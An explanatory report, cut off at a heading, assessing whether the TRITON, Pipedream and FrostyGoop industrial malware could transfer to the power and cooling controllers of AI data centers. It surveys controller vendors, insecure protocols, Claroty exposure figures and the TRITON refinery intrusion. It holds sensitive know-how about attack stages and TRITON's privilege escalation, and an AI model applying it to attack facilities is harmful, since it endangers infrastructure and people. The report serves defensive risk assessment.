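# Whether industrial control system attack toolkits transfer to data center facility equipment

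## What controls a data center's power and cooling, and what does it mean for an attack tool to transfer?

A data center is a building that houses servers, which need uninterrupted electricity and cooling. Small industrial control computers run the pumps, chillers, switchgear and generators that supply both. Refineries, waterworks and power stations use computers of the same general type. Since 2010, researchers have found a handful of malicious programs that interfere with such computers directly. The question is whether three of them, TRITON, Pipedream and FrostyGoop, which were built to attack plants and utilities, would also work against a data center, and in particular against an AI campus (a group of data center buildings for AI computing that sometimes has its own power plant).

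Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2023 guide to OT security, counts both industrial control systems (ICS) and building automation as OT, so a data center's plant rooms are OT just as a refinery is. Cisco (2026), which sells network security for these rooms, says the equipment in them includes power monitoring systems, relays, meters, switchgear, generator and battery management, and the building controls server.

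### From a temperature reading to a pump

The basic unit of such a system is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor applies it. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program called the control logic. Engineers write the control logic for one installation, with its particular pumps and sensors, and keep it in a project file. They read it, change it and load it into the PLC using the PLC maker's engineering software, which usually runs on an ordinary Windows workstation.

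In *Model-based data center cooling controls comparative co-design*, Grahovac, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) simulated a chilled-water plant for a data center in Sacramento, California, and its control logic is a convenient example. A sensor measures the temperature of the air that a fan blows into the server room, which the logic tries to keep at 27 °C. When the air is too warm, the logic generates cooling requests, and once there are enough of them it switches the plant on. As requests increase, the logic raises the pressure target of the pump that circulates the chilled water, so that more water flows through the cooling coil. The logic starts to lower the water's temperature target only after the pressure target reaches its maximum. The circulating water passes through an economizer, a heat exchanger that releases heat outdoors through a cooling tower, and then through a chiller if the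 economizer doesn't cool it enough.

The same reading also travels over the network to the building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that supervise cooling, ventilation and related building equipment. An operator can watch the reading on a screen there and change the set point. The terms for these systems are used loosely. Mission Critical's *Managing thermal loads in a colocation data center* gives seven names for cooling controls, including BMS and PLC, which differ in meaning but serve a similar purpose. A facility with a "BMS" may therefore control its pumps with PLCs or with dedicated building controllers, which greatly affects whether a tool written to attack PLCs would work there.

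Accounts of attacks on this equipment also often mention Modbus, OPC UA and CODESYS. Modbus is a simple, widely used protocol for reading and writing values in controllers, and its standard form has no authentication. OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices and software from different makers. CODESYS is third-party PLC software that many makers build into their own controllers.

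### From the grid to the generator

Power equipment follows the same pattern, with less time to spare. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* lists the usual parts: utility lines, transformers, generator sets, switchgear and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which power the servers from stored energy until another source takes over. An automatic transfer switch sits between the grid and the generator. Grbic notes in *Application example* that these switches move the cooling systems to backup power as well as the computing load, so the pumps in the Sacramento example would depend on them too.

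*Transfer switch set up for reliability and efficiency, part 1*, written by Olson for the generator maker Cummins, describes how a transfer switch moves a load from the grid to a generator. When grid power fails, a timer in the switch runs for about one second so that a brief dip does not start the engine. The switch then sends a start command. The generator cranks, accelerates and builds up voltage, and a second timer gives it a moment to stabilize. The switch opens its grid contacts and, a fraction of a second later, closes its generator contacts. If the load includes equipment that protects people's safety, local codes allow ten seconds for the whole sequence. The return to grid power is slower because engineers can set the switch to hold the load on the generator for up to 30 minutes after grid power comes back, in case it fails again. The engine then runs for roughly ten more minutes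 to cool down.

A PLC can run this sequence. DatacenterDynamics' *PLC-based automatic transfer switches in the data center*, an opinion piece from a maker of such equipment, argues for "closed transition", in which both sources feed the load together for no more than about 100 milliseconds so that power to the servers is not interrupted. The two sources have to match in phase, voltage and frequency before the contacts close, and a mismatch can damage the generator. Campuses with their own generation have more layers of control. Emerson's *How Integrated Automation Platforms Enable Resilient Data Center Microgrids* describes controls on each generator and a layer above them that starts the generators in order, synchronizes them and restores power to parts of the site by priority.

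Engineers use more than software to protect against hazards like a mistimed connection. An interlock is a protection, often hardwired, that prevents an unsafe state whatever a controller commands. A simple example, in a transfer switch not meant for closed transition, is a mechanical linkage that stops both sides from closing at once. Some industries also install separate safety controllers, whose only function is to bring a process to a safe state when it passes set limits. NIST associates the formal version of these systems with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes.

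Cooling and power may also have separate control systems. *Data center automation*, by Ungar, attributes this split to the way construction contracts are divided. The mechanical contractor supplies the BMS, the electrical contractor supplies the power monitoring, and nobody is responsible for connecting them. Ungar, who works for ABB, which sells an industrial automation system to replace both, regards the division as duplicated effort. It probably is, but it also hinders intruders, because access to the cooling controls doesn't necessarily give them access to the power controls. A merged system could remove that obstacle. At one site in the article, with a computing load of 15 megawatts, staff can already supervise cooling, power and energy metering from a single room, across equipment from at least six manufacturers.

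### Which malware addresses controllers?

A plant can lose production to malware that never sends a message to a controller. Ransomware that encrypts the Windows computers in a control room takes away the operators' screens and perhaps the engineering software. The PLCs may well keep running their loops, but nobody can see what they are doing, and operators may shut the process down as a precaution. Other malware sends commands to the controllers themselves and can make a pump or breaker do something its owner did not intend.

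Wylie (2025) bases a definition of ICS malware on this difference in *Understanding ICS Malware*, a paper for the industrial security company Dragos. The definition has three conditions. The software must be ICS-capable, meaning it contains functions for navigating, changing or retrieving information from OT networks, devices or software. Its developers must have intended to harm an OT environment, and it must work well enough to cause an adverse effect there.

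The first condition decides most cases. Wylie tests for it by asking, "Does this code require an OT environment to be effective?" EKANS, a ransomware family from 2020, could terminate industrial programs on a Windows computer, but Wylie excludes it because ending a process is a Windows function, whatever the process is. IOControl, a harder case, is a Linux backdoor that attackers put on more than 400 devices and firewalls in 2023 and 2024. It can wipe a device's storage, but it also falls outside the definition because the same code would work on an IP camera or a games console.

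The definition's intent requirement excludes other programs. A program that Dragos found in 2023 had roughly 175 exploits for industrial products, including Schneider Electric's Modicon controllers, and partial support for 19 industrial protocols. Dragos could not establish that anyone intended it for attacks and classified it as a probable testing tool. Wylie concedes that someone could still abuse it, so the definition is not a reliable measure of danger.

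By June 2025 Dragos recognized nine examples of ICS malware: Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, CRASHOVERRIDE, TRISIS, Industroyer2, Pipedream, Fuxnet and FrostyGoop. Wylie stresses that ordinary malware and the misuse of legitimate tools are far more common threats to OT. Because "adverse effect" includes espionage, the list includes both Havex, which gathered information, and Stuxnet, which reportedly destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Inclusion on the list is therefore not evidence that a program can do physical damage, let alone in a different kind of building.

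TRITON, which Dragos calls TRISIS, is one of the three toolkits at issue. It targets Schneider Electric's Triconex line of safety controllers. Attackers deployed it in 2017 at an oil and gas facility in Saudi Arabia, where investigators judged that it had probably caused several shutdowns.

Pipedream, also called Incontroller, is a set of separate components that became public in 2022. One targets controllers that run CODESYS, and another targets PLCs made by Omron.

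FrostyGoop sends commands over Modbus. Dragos discovered it in 2024 and ties it to an attack that disrupted heating in hundreds of apartment buildings in Ukraine.

### Getting in, and then the engineering

None of these programs is a complete attack by itself. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides attacks on industrial systems into two stages. The distinction matters in practice to OT security specialists because an attacker can succeed in the first stage and still fail in the second.

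Stage 1 is much like any other intrusion. The attackers research the target, prepare a way in, gain access, set up a channel for sending commands, explore the network, and copy what they find. In an industrial company, the most valuable files are documents about the process and the project files that hold control logic. Some of these are stored on the business network or with a supplier, so attackers can copy them without accessing a controller. If the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet, attackers may be able to skip Stage 1.

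In stage 2 the attackers build a capability that will have the effect they want at that one installation. Assante and Lee divide this stage into three phases. In the development phase, the attackers usually work on their own premises from stolen data, which makes the work very hard for the victim to notice and can leave a long gap between the break-in and anything visible. In the validation phase, they test the capability on similar or identically configured equipment, which they may have to buy if they want a serious effect. In the last phase, they deliver the capability and carry out the attack, perhaps while feeding the operators false readings so that everything looks normal.

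This work is necessary because two plants with the same PLC can have different piping, limits and logic, and an attacker who wants a predictable result has to understand the particular combination. How much the attacker has to understand depends on the aim. Assante and Lee rate disrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating the process in a designed way, and keeping the option to attack again as harder still. Even a scan of an industrial network can accidentally knock out a communication card, which they count as an unintended effect of stage 1.

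The paper's two cases differ widely. The Havex campaign collected data from thousands of sites over at least three years, and the paper found no documented stage 2 activity. The Stuxnet attackers completed both stages at a single facility, after what may have been years of gathering information, and their code acted only when it found particular Siemens controllers under particular conditions. Two cases are little evidence for a general model, and Stuxnet is close to the most demanding example available. The model is also older than TRITON, Pipedream and FrostyGoop. It explains why stage 2 exists but gives no figure for how much of that work a ready-made toolkit would save.

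### Three levels of transfer

That saving depends on what carries over from the old target to the new one. The following sections assess every tool against three levels of reuse.

Protocol transfer means that the tool can exchange valid messages with the equipment. If the tool and a cooling pump's controller both use Modbus, the tool can read numbers from the controller and perhaps write new ones. The numbers come without labels, so the attacker can't tell from these messages alone which number is a pump speed.

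Device transfer means that the tool can control a particular device model. The attacker needs to know how the model stores its settings or how to load a program into it, and sometimes details of its internal software. In an extreme case, Wylie found that TRITON's code contained fixed memory addresses from the Triconex controller's operating software. Such knowledge is of little use on a different product, even one from the same maker.

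Site transfer means the tool can produce the intended physical effect at a given facility. Site-specific engineering is the work an attacker must do to produce that effect at one facility and cannot reuse from an earlier attack.

The Sacramento simulation suggests how much plants can differ from site to site. Grahovac and colleagues designed two versions of the plant for the same constant load in the same city. One has three pumps on the loop that carries heat to the cooling tower, and five temperature sensors. The other has one pump and a pair of isolation valves on that loop, seven sensors, and different control logic. An attacker who had mastered one version would have to study the other separately, even if both ran on the same model of PLC. Attacking the obvious target, the chiller, might also have little effect. In the simulation the economizer could meet nearly the whole load without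 the chiller, so a successful command to stop the chiller might leave the servers about as cool as before for much of the year. The same command could matter a great deal at a plant in a hotter climate or one with no economizer. Grahovac and colleagues also point out that a real plant would probably have a manual override, which their simulated one lacks.

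## Which controllers do data centers use, and how much of it is Schneider Electric equipment?

Data center operators rarely publish the makes and models in their plant rooms, so most of the public evidence comes from manufacturers' manuals, design guides and customer stories. A customer story is an advertisement, and the customer is usually anonymous, but it shows that a particular controller does a particular job in at least one data center. Design guides and brochures are weaker evidence because they describe what a manufacturer hopes to sell. These documents agree fairly well about which kinds of controller do which jobs, but they are almost useless for estimating any brand's share.

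### Switchgear, transfer switches and generators

A transfer switch usually has its own small controller, and a larger power system may add a PLC to coordinate several switches and breakers. Schneider Electric's *Power Source and Load Control (NEMA)* (2023), a design guide for "large and critical buildings", describes one such system. Protection relays, which trip a breaker when they detect an electrical fault, monitor the grid and generator supplies. Transfer switches from ASCO, a Schneider brand, report their own status. The automation controller can be ASCO's power control system, a terminal unit called the PowerLogic T300, or a Modicon M340 or M580 PLC. Newer devices communicate over Ethernet, while some older ones use serial Modbus, which is slower. Because the guide covers critical buildings in general, it makes it plausible that data center switchgear uses a Modicon PLC, but it doesn't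 document a case.

Emerson's *Data Center Power Company Upgraded Their Equipment to the Next Level*, from 2023, is firmer evidence. The customer, a US company that builds backup power and cooling systems for data centers, had long used an older PLC, the Series 90-30. It switched to Emerson's PACSystems RX3i over a weekend, keeping the existing wiring and nearly all of the control logic. The new controller exchanges data with the old input and output modules over PROFINET, an industrial Ethernet protocol. Engineers can also program it to signal the heating and air conditioning to use less power when a generator approaches its maximum output. A power controller in such a system can therefore reduce the cooling, so the division Ungar describes between power and cooling controls is incomplete.

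Old controllers can stay in service for a long time. According to Caterpillar's *Partnership in Protection*, the switchgear that connects several generators to one load lasts around 15 to 20 years, and managers with tight budgets postpone replacing it as long as they can. An older data center may therefore contain several generations of controller, while a new AI campus should be more uniform, at least at first.

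Generator controllers are less well documented. Engine makers often supply the whole backup system. Rehlko's *Data Center Application*, for example, describes an order of three 2,000-kilowatt diesel generators, switchgear and automatic transfer switches for one multinational company. Neither Rehlko nor Caterpillar names the controllers in these packages. However, ABB's *Industrial automation in data centers* attributes an outage at an Amazon data center to a problem with a PLC's ground-fault detection. The outage was an accident, but it means that at least one very large operator has had a PLC whose malfunction could contribute to a loss of service.

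### UPS and power meters

A UPS has a built-in controller that runs its manufacturer's software. Site engineers adjust its settings but do not write control logic for it as they would for a PLC. Schneider sells the Galaxy and Easy UPS lines. Vertiv, another large supplier of data center equipment, sells the Liebert line, which Emerson used to own. Emerson's *Liebert IntelliSlot Modbus 485, Modbus IP and BACnet IP Reference Guide* describes plug-in cards that let Liebert equipment communicate over Modbus or BACnet, a protocol designed for building equipment. These cards translate between the building's network and the equipment's internal controls, so an outsider who can send valid messages to a card can use only the functions the manufacturer has made available through it.

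Power meters mostly take measurements, which they send to an electrical power monitoring system (EPMS) that shows operators the state of the supply. Ungar recounts that in early data centers, the vendor of the electrical equipment provided the EPMS and tied it closely to its own products, which made it hard to mix brands. Operators can now buy the system separately. ABB (2025) describes supplying both power distribution and a monitoring system to NEXTDC, an Australian data center company with 300 megawatts of customer capacity.

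The most detailed public account of an EPMS comes from Rockwell Automation, a Schneider competitor. *Cloud content and connectivity kept alive with faster automation* (June 2024) describes a system that ControlSoft, an Irish engineering firm, built for a global data center operator using two of Rockwell's PLC lines, ControlLogix and MicroLogix. The system can record more than 500,000 electrical parameters and timestamp events to within a millisecond. A typical BMS is accurate only to a couple of seconds, so when a fault sets off a cascade of alarms, operators can't tell which came first.

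After the first installation, the client asked for two more within the month and assured ControlSoft that they would be the same. Almost everything except ControlSoft's own equipment turned out to be different. The firm still finished in days rather than months, because it had already programmed most types of field device into the PLC, so an installer only had to select each device's model and address. Standard software can evidently handle a lot of variation between sites. But ControlSoft had the owner's cooperation, and its system monitored the power supply, which is easier than controlling it.

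### Chillers, pumps and liquid cooling

Much of the cooling plant comes with a controller that the equipment maker chose. The PLC manufacturer Unitronics addresses those makers in *What Does a Chiller Skid Have to Do With a $10 Billion Data Center?* (2026). A chiller skid is a chiller with its pumps and pipes on a single frame. The control work Unitronics describes is ordinary PLC programming that would be familiar to an engineer who had done it in a factory: reading temperature sensors, adjusting valves, setting alarms for high pressure and low flow, and changing pump speeds through electronic drives.

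AI servers have made coolant distribution units (CDUs) common. A CDU circulates liquid through the server racks, transfers the heat to the building's water loop, and regulates the liquid's temperature, flow and pressure. PLCs are well documented in these units. Motivair, a US maker of liquid cooling, uses one to run a CDU that can remove up to 2.3 megawatts of heat. Motivair's *Remote Communication* states that the PLC can connect to a BMS over Modbus, BACnet or LON, another building protocol, and that the connection allows remote changes to set points as well as alarms. A Vertiv CDU manual (2025) also covers Modbus and BACnet.

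The brand of PLC inside a CDU varies. Unitronics' *When One PLC Solution Controls a Data Center Cooling System* describes a ready-made kit for CDU makers, based on the company's UniStream PLC, with Modbus and BACnet connections. ABB supplies the pump drives for CDUs from the British firm Excool, and each drive contains a miniature PLC that serves as a fallback if the main communication fails. Motivair doesn't say whose PLC it uses. A buyer who orders a CDU by its cooling capacity may well not know which PLC it contains, and an equipment list with one line per CDU would not show it.

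### Air handling and the BMS

Ordinary buildings usually control fans, dampers and valves with direct digital controllers (DDCs), which are small computers made specifically for building equipment. Data centers use both DDCs and PLCs. Siemens' *The quest for 99.999%*, from August 2025, describes a setup that the company calls typical of the data centers it has equipped. The setup uses pairs of S7-1500 PLCs and SICAM A8000 terminal units, and Siemens' list of offerings for it also includes Desigo PXC, a DDC, and Desigo CC, its BMS software. Siemens' *Reference Architecture II* allows either a DDC or a PLC for the air conditioning of the data halls, so two halls built to that design could have different types of controller.

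The top-level BMS may itself be an industrial control system. Rockwell Automation's *Data Centers* describes a new US facility for a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers for cloud and internet services. The customer wanted one BMS for water treatment, fuel, electrical distribution and air conditioning, and Rockwell supplied ControlLogix PLCs in redundant pairs and its factory supervision software. The new system also had to connect to an existing building automation system. ABB installed a single system for building management, power management and ventilation at one of the Middle East's largest data centers, in Israel. ABB also markets PLCs to data centers, and its range includes the AC500 line.

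In these cases, data centers use factory-grade PLCs rather than office-building controls, sometimes for nearly everything, so industrial malware may have equipment to target there. The cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because PLC makers choose to publicize such projects.

### On-site power plants

A campus that generates its own electricity needs power-station controls. Emerson's *Coordinated Microgrid Control for a North American Hyperscale Data Center Campus* describes a site in development that will operate independently of the public grid. Its developers chose Ovation, Emerson's control platform for power and water utilities, to coordinate the generators, energy storage, electrical network and supporting plant. Ovation is a distributed control system, in which many controllers share one engineering environment and one set of operator screens.

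The job is harder than running an ordinary power station in at least one respect, because the computing load can rise or fall very suddenly and there is no grid to absorb the difference. But a utility might own the same kind of equipment, so experience from attacks on utilities applies more directly to this part of a campus than to its server halls. This example is one project by one supplier, and other self-powered campuses may have chosen different systems.

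### What the Schneider Electric name covers

Schneider Electric sells products for nearly every function described so far. Its *Partnering to Create Data Centers of the Future* lists switchgear, transformers, UPS, chillers, room cooling, building controllers, PLCs and the software that supervises them. The company says that its customers include the ten leading cloud and service providers, and that it helped bring 5 gigawatts of new data center construction into service in 2022. If these claims are even roughly right, most large campuses probably contain some Schneider product. But that product could be a circuit breaker or a rack, so each product line has to be considered separately.

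| Schneider Electric line | Main purpose | Published link to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Modicon M221, M241, M251, M258, M262 | Controlling individual machines | No installation found for any model |
| Modicon M340 | Mid-sized industrial processes and infrastructure | Design guide for power transfer in critical buildings |
| Modicon M580 | Larger processes that must keep running | The same guide, and a company statement about data center cooling |
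| Modicon M171, M172, M173 | Heating, ventilation, refrigeration and pumping | None specific to data centers found |
| SpaceLogic | Building equipment, under a BMS | Part of the data center range |
| Galaxy and Easy UPS | Backup power for servers | Part of the data center range |
| PowerLogic meters and relays | Measuring and protecting electrical supplies | Relays in the design guide for critical buildings |
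| Triconex | Bringing hazardous processes to a safe state | None found |

Most of the confusion comes from the Modicon name, which covers controllers built for different uses. Schneider Electric's *Modicon* lists the M221 to M262 as controllers for automated machines, and the M340 and M580 as controllers for industrial processes. Even among the machine controllers, engineers program the M221 and M241 with different software, according to a Schneider Electric product list, so an attacker's familiarity with the M221 is only partly useful on the M241.

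Schneider's data center brochure says only that PLCs "from trusted names like Zelio Logic and Modicon" support its power and building software and are available with 40 to 2,400 inputs and outputs. Zelio Logic, a range of very small controllers, stops at 40, and an older Schneider Electric list gives a maximum of 2,400 for the M258, a Modicon machine controller. This is weak evidence that the brochure is referring to Modicon's machine controllers, since the figures could equally have been copied from a general catalog.

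The PLC with the best evidence of data center use is the M580. In a post marking its tenth anniversary, Schneider Electric lists managing data center cooling among its uses. The company also says that more than 150,000 systems worldwide contain an M580, without dividing them by industry, and that the PLC supports Modbus TCP (Modbus over Ethernet) and EtherNet/IP, another industrial protocol. These are the manufacturer's own claims, and the post doesn't name a site that uses the M580 for cooling. Rockwell, Emerson and ABB have each published more specific accounts of their systems in data centers.

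The lack of a documented installation may be weak evidence that data centers don't use Schneider's machine controllers. Schneider intends these controllers for machines, which include chillers and CDUs, and it also recommends its Modicon logic controllers for heating and ventilation. A cooling manufacturer could put an M241 inside its product without the data center's owner ever listing a Modicon. It is unknown how often manufacturers do this.

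The M171, M172 and M173 are a separate family despite their similar names. According to Schneider Electric's *Modicon M171/M172 Logic Controller*, they have their own engineering software and are designed for heating, ventilation, refrigeration and pumping systems. Schneider Electric's *Modicon M171/M172/M173 HVAC Solutions* lists Ethernet, Modbus and BACnet as standard on the M172. The M172 would suit a data center's cooling plant well, but that is not evidence that any data center uses it.

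A data center without a hazardous process has little reason to buy a Triconex system, although a campus with its own power plant might be an exception. The controller pages of the data center brochure list SpaceLogic, Zelio and Modicon products but not Triconex. Schneider Electric's brochure for the safety version of the M580 groups Triconex with safety systems for critical industrial processes.

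### Reference designs for AI data halls

Schneider's position could become stronger in AI facilities than in older data centers. Facilities Dive reported in September 2025 that the company had bought 75% of Motivair and planned to acquire the rest in 2028, which makes Motivair's CDUs Schneider products whatever PLC they contain. According to the same article, Schneider also developed two reference designs with Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips. Customers can copy or adapt these tested plans. One covers a data hall with up to 1,152 AI processors and racks that draw as much as 142 kilowatts each.

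The other, Schneider Electric's *AI Infrastructure and Liquid-cooled Controls Design* (2025), is a plan for the controls of the cooling plant, the CDUs and the electrical distribution in a single data hall. It connects the power monitoring and the BMS to Mission Control, Nvidia's software for operating AI clusters. Schneider announced it as a "plug-and-play" system. Schneider's summary of the design describes these functions but doesn't give controller models. Schneider has since started on a successor for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, which also builds on its controls designs, according to Control Global's *Schneider, Aveva and Nvidia develop blueprints for AI factories*.

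Some Schneider Electric designs specify cooling products. For example, *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters* uses the company's own Uniflair chillers and fan walls. If many campuses copy designs like these, their equipment will become more alike, and an attacker could reuse more of the work from one site at the next. However, we can't tell from a published design how many customers have built it, and customers can substitute other brands.

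### What Claroty counted

Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a survey of installed equipment. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which here means networked devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Claroty, which sells security products for such systems, analyzed 750,805 devices at what it describes as the world's biggest data center facilities. Of these, 289,010 are ordinary IT equipment, 191,110 are operational technology (OT) devices, and 96,108 are connected devices such as environmental sensors. The remaining 174,577 are what Claroty calls data center infrastructure, including power monitoring, power distribution, cooling and building management.

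Claroty's protocol figures are the most relevant to the three toolkits. It found that 88% of BMS devices communicate over insecure protocols, which lack basic protections such as authentication or encryption. The share is 85% for OT control systems, 86% for UPS and 82% for power monitoring. Modbus is the most common of these protocols outside the BMS, and 83% of all the OT devices use it. BACnet is the most common in the BMS, where 42% of devices use it. Manufacturers' manuals also show that almost every cooling or power product with a published interface offers Modbus, BACnet or both.

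Protocol transfer, the lowest of the three levels of reuse, is therefore likely for any tool that uses Modbus. The percentages don't establish anything more, because Claroty does not separate devices that accept commands from those that only report readings, and a power meter may do little except report.

The study is best known for finding that 32,157 infrastructure devices, or 18%, are "one hop" from a risky internet connection. This means they sit next to a system that makes outbound internet connections Claroty considers risky. An attacker would still have to take over that system and then get from it to the device. Claroty counts far fewer infrastructure devices, 993, that are directly exposed. It gives their share as 0.4%, although its own totals work out to nearly 0.6%.

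The one-hop share is 41% for power distribution units (which supply electricity to the server racks), about a third for cooling, 20% for power monitoring, and 14% for the BMS. Together, these four types account for fewer than half of the 32,157 devices. The rest presumably includes physical security and fire protection equipment, which Claroty also counts as infrastructure but which has little to do with keeping servers powered and cool.

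It is hard to judge how far these findings apply to other data centers. The two-sentence methodology statement in Claroty's (2026) press release doesn't give the number of sites, their owners or countries, or how Claroty selected them. The data may well come from customers' networks, since the company's products compile this kind of inventory. Operators who pay for OT monitoring could be more careful than average or have had more reason to worry. The report also gives two totals for BMS devices, 39,335 and 66,395, without explaining the difference. Claroty has a commercial interest in large numbers, because the measures it recommends, such as exposure management and threat detection, are close to what it sells. The protocol figures are more trustworthy than the one-hop figures, because the manuals independently support them and they don't depend on an unpublished judgment about which connections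 are risky.

Claroty names no controller models or manufacturers, and it does not separate AI campuses from other data centers. There is no public census of the controller models in AI campuses. Schneider's share of those controllers is therefore unknown, and so is the number of campuses vulnerable to a toolkit that "works on Schneider equipment." To identify the controllers at its own site, an operator has to check the control panels it ordered and ask suppliers what is inside the chillers, CDUs and generator packages.

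## Does TRITON threaten anything in a data center?

TRITON attacks only Triconex safety controllers, so the main concern on an AI campus is an on-site power plant, where fuel and fast-spinning machinery create hazards that server halls don't have. How much TRITON matters to a campus power plant depends on what it did at the only plant where it has been reported and how much of that attack was specific to that site.

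### Two shutdowns in Saudi Arabia

Safety controllers are PLCs designed to be more reliable than ordinary ones and to fail predictably. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a Triconex controller has three processor modules that run the same logic and vote on the result, and it takes a module out of service if that module disagrees with the other two.

The fullest public timeline of the attack is Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which relies on published reports and was funded by the US Department of Energy. According to the laboratory, the intruders had entered a refinery's business network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. Around May 29 they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation, from which they could reach the safety controllers. On June 2 one Triconex controller tripped and the refinery stopped. Schneider Electric's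 engineers attributed the trip to a mechanical failure, and production resumed after a week. The intruders kept their access and continued testing for two more months. At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, six Triconex controllers began a safety shutdown, which halted production for ten days but caused no physical damage.

The intruders probably did not mean to stop the plant. Idaho National Laboratory traces the August shutdown to a check that compares the program code on a controller's redundant processors. The check failed, so the controllers put the process into a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly the controllers detected to bugs in the malware. Without those bugs, the intruders might have stayed hidden for much longer. E&E News, which investigated the case in 2019 using unpublished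 documents and interviews, reports that the control room staff saw nothing unusual that evening on their screens or in the plant. In June, Schneider's specialists had taken the faulty controller back to their laboratory without finding the cause.

Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarizes a US indictment that adds some details. Some of the refinery's Triconex controllers would accept new code only after someone turned a physical key to the "program" position. On others the key was already in that position, and the intruders installed an early version of TRITON on one of these. That controller protected equipment for sulfur recovery and burner management, which supervises the flames in furnaces and boilers. Its failure to act in an emergency could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The intruders used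 an updated version of TRITON for the second attempt.

### How much of this is certain?

Several organizations have analyzed TRITON's code and largely agree on what it does. The facts about the plant and the people involved are less certain.

Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News both identify the victim as Petro Rabigh, a large refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* mentions only a foreign refinery. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the research organization MITRE, notes that no company has identified itself as the victim. The name is very probably right, because SecurityWeek treats it as common knowledge among security specialists, and Saudi financial news reported on August 14, 2017, that Petro Rabigh had resolved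 a "brief outage."

Accounts differ more on how long the intruders were inside. The indictment alleges a conspiracy that lasted from May to September 2017. Mandiant, a security company that worked on the response, puts the start much earlier. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders had been in the victim's networks for almost a year before they gained access to the safety workstation. If Idaho National Laboratory has the right date for that access, they broke in around the middle of 2016. Mandiant's estimate deserves more weight because its staff examined the networks, while an indictment may cover only the acts that prosecutors can tie to a defendant. Some of the intruders' tools dated from 2014.

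The laboratory's figure of about $938,000 in lost revenue is hard to believe. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or roughly $1 million an hour. The laboratory describes a complete shutdown of the facility, which should have cost far more over ten days. E&E News describes a partial shutdown, but even that would have to have been very small to match the figure.

The attackers' purpose is also uncertain. Dragos' later analysis, *TRISIS Takeaways*, argues that they probably wanted more than a shutdown because they could have caused one by simpler means. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) thinks someone very likely also developed a tool to attack the plant's normal controls at the same time, but no such tool has come to light. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders had a foothold in the normal control system but didn't use it to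 study or tamper with the plant's operations. This suggests that they wanted the option to attack later and weren't about to cause an explosion.

SecurityWeek quotes Lee, Dragos' chief executive, as calling TRITON "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people." Dragos was more cautious in its 2017 report, writing that TRITON could lead to deaths, but "not easily nor likely directly." The malware could remove a protection, but the process would also have to become dangerous while the protection was missing.

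The evidence suggests that TsNIIKhM, a Russian government research institute, was responsible for the intrusion. The security company FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, linked the intrusion to the institute in 2018 but acknowledged, according to E&E News, that it had no specific evidence that the institute had written TRITON. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020, and the FBI now names it as the group that deployed the malware. The indictment charges a programmer who worked there and alleges that the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them.

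### What TRITON added to the controller

CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes TRITON, which it calls HatMan, as having two parts. One runs on a Windows computer in the safety network and imitates Schneider's engineering software to send the controller what looks like an ordinary program change. The other part is inside that change and, once the controller runs it, exploits a previously unknown flaw to gain full privileges. It then adds a hidden function to the copy of the operating software in the controller's memory.

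This function lets the attacker read the controller's memory, change it, and run new code while the controller keeps working. It doesn't alter the plant's safety logic by itself. To disable a protection, such as a pressure limit, the attacker would still have to find it in the logic, decide what to change, and send further commands. The FBI says the August shutdown and the discovery of the malware prevented the attack from reaching its full capabilities.

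CISA's analysis with Schneider Electric shows that TRITON exploited at least one vulnerability. Dragos had stated in 2017 that it exploited none, but Dragos did not have all the files when it wrote its first report.

The code works only on a narrow range of equipment. CISA found that it affects one model of main processor, the MP3008, running firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. Dragos ran it unchanged on 10.2 and 10.4, and E&E News reports that the refinery used 10.3. The range is narrow partly because TRITON relies on fixed memory addresses, which Wylie found in its code, and partly because newer Triconex controllers have a different type of processor, which would require a different version of the malware. CISA cautions that nobody knows whether an adjusted version, or one that exploits another flaw, could compromise the newer controllers. Schneider fixed the original flaw in version 11.3,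 released in 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older controllers were still in use.

### A narrow tool and a reusable idea

Dragos judged in 2017 that TRITON was "highly targeted" and probably not an immediate threat to other Schneider Electric customers, mainly because specialists design each safety system around the hazards of one process. Dragos expected that moving the attack to another plant, even one with the same devices, would be extremely difficult.

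Dragos considers a shutdown easier to cause than physical damage, because any unexplained change in a safety system may be enough to make operators stop and investigate. To cause physical damage, an attacker has to know where losing a protection would let the process run out of control with no mechanical backup to prevent it. Dragos doubts that anyone could learn this from spying on the network alone.

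The evidence still supports this verdict nine years later, as there is no public report of TRITON at a second plant. Miller and colleagues found the same group inside another critical infrastructure facility, but they describe intrusion activity and a new set of tools there.

However, Dragos also called the attack a blueprint for others, and this may matter more than the malware itself. The developers wrote code for Triconex because their victim used it, and Dragos assumes that they would have written it for another brand if the plant had used one. CISA notes that copies of the malware are public and could help someone attack other safety systems. SecurityWeek reports that the group later targeted sites with different safety systems. A campus operator therefore needs to know which of its safety functions someone could reprogram over a network, as well as whether it owns an old Triconex controller.

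### Where would an AI campus have a safety controller?

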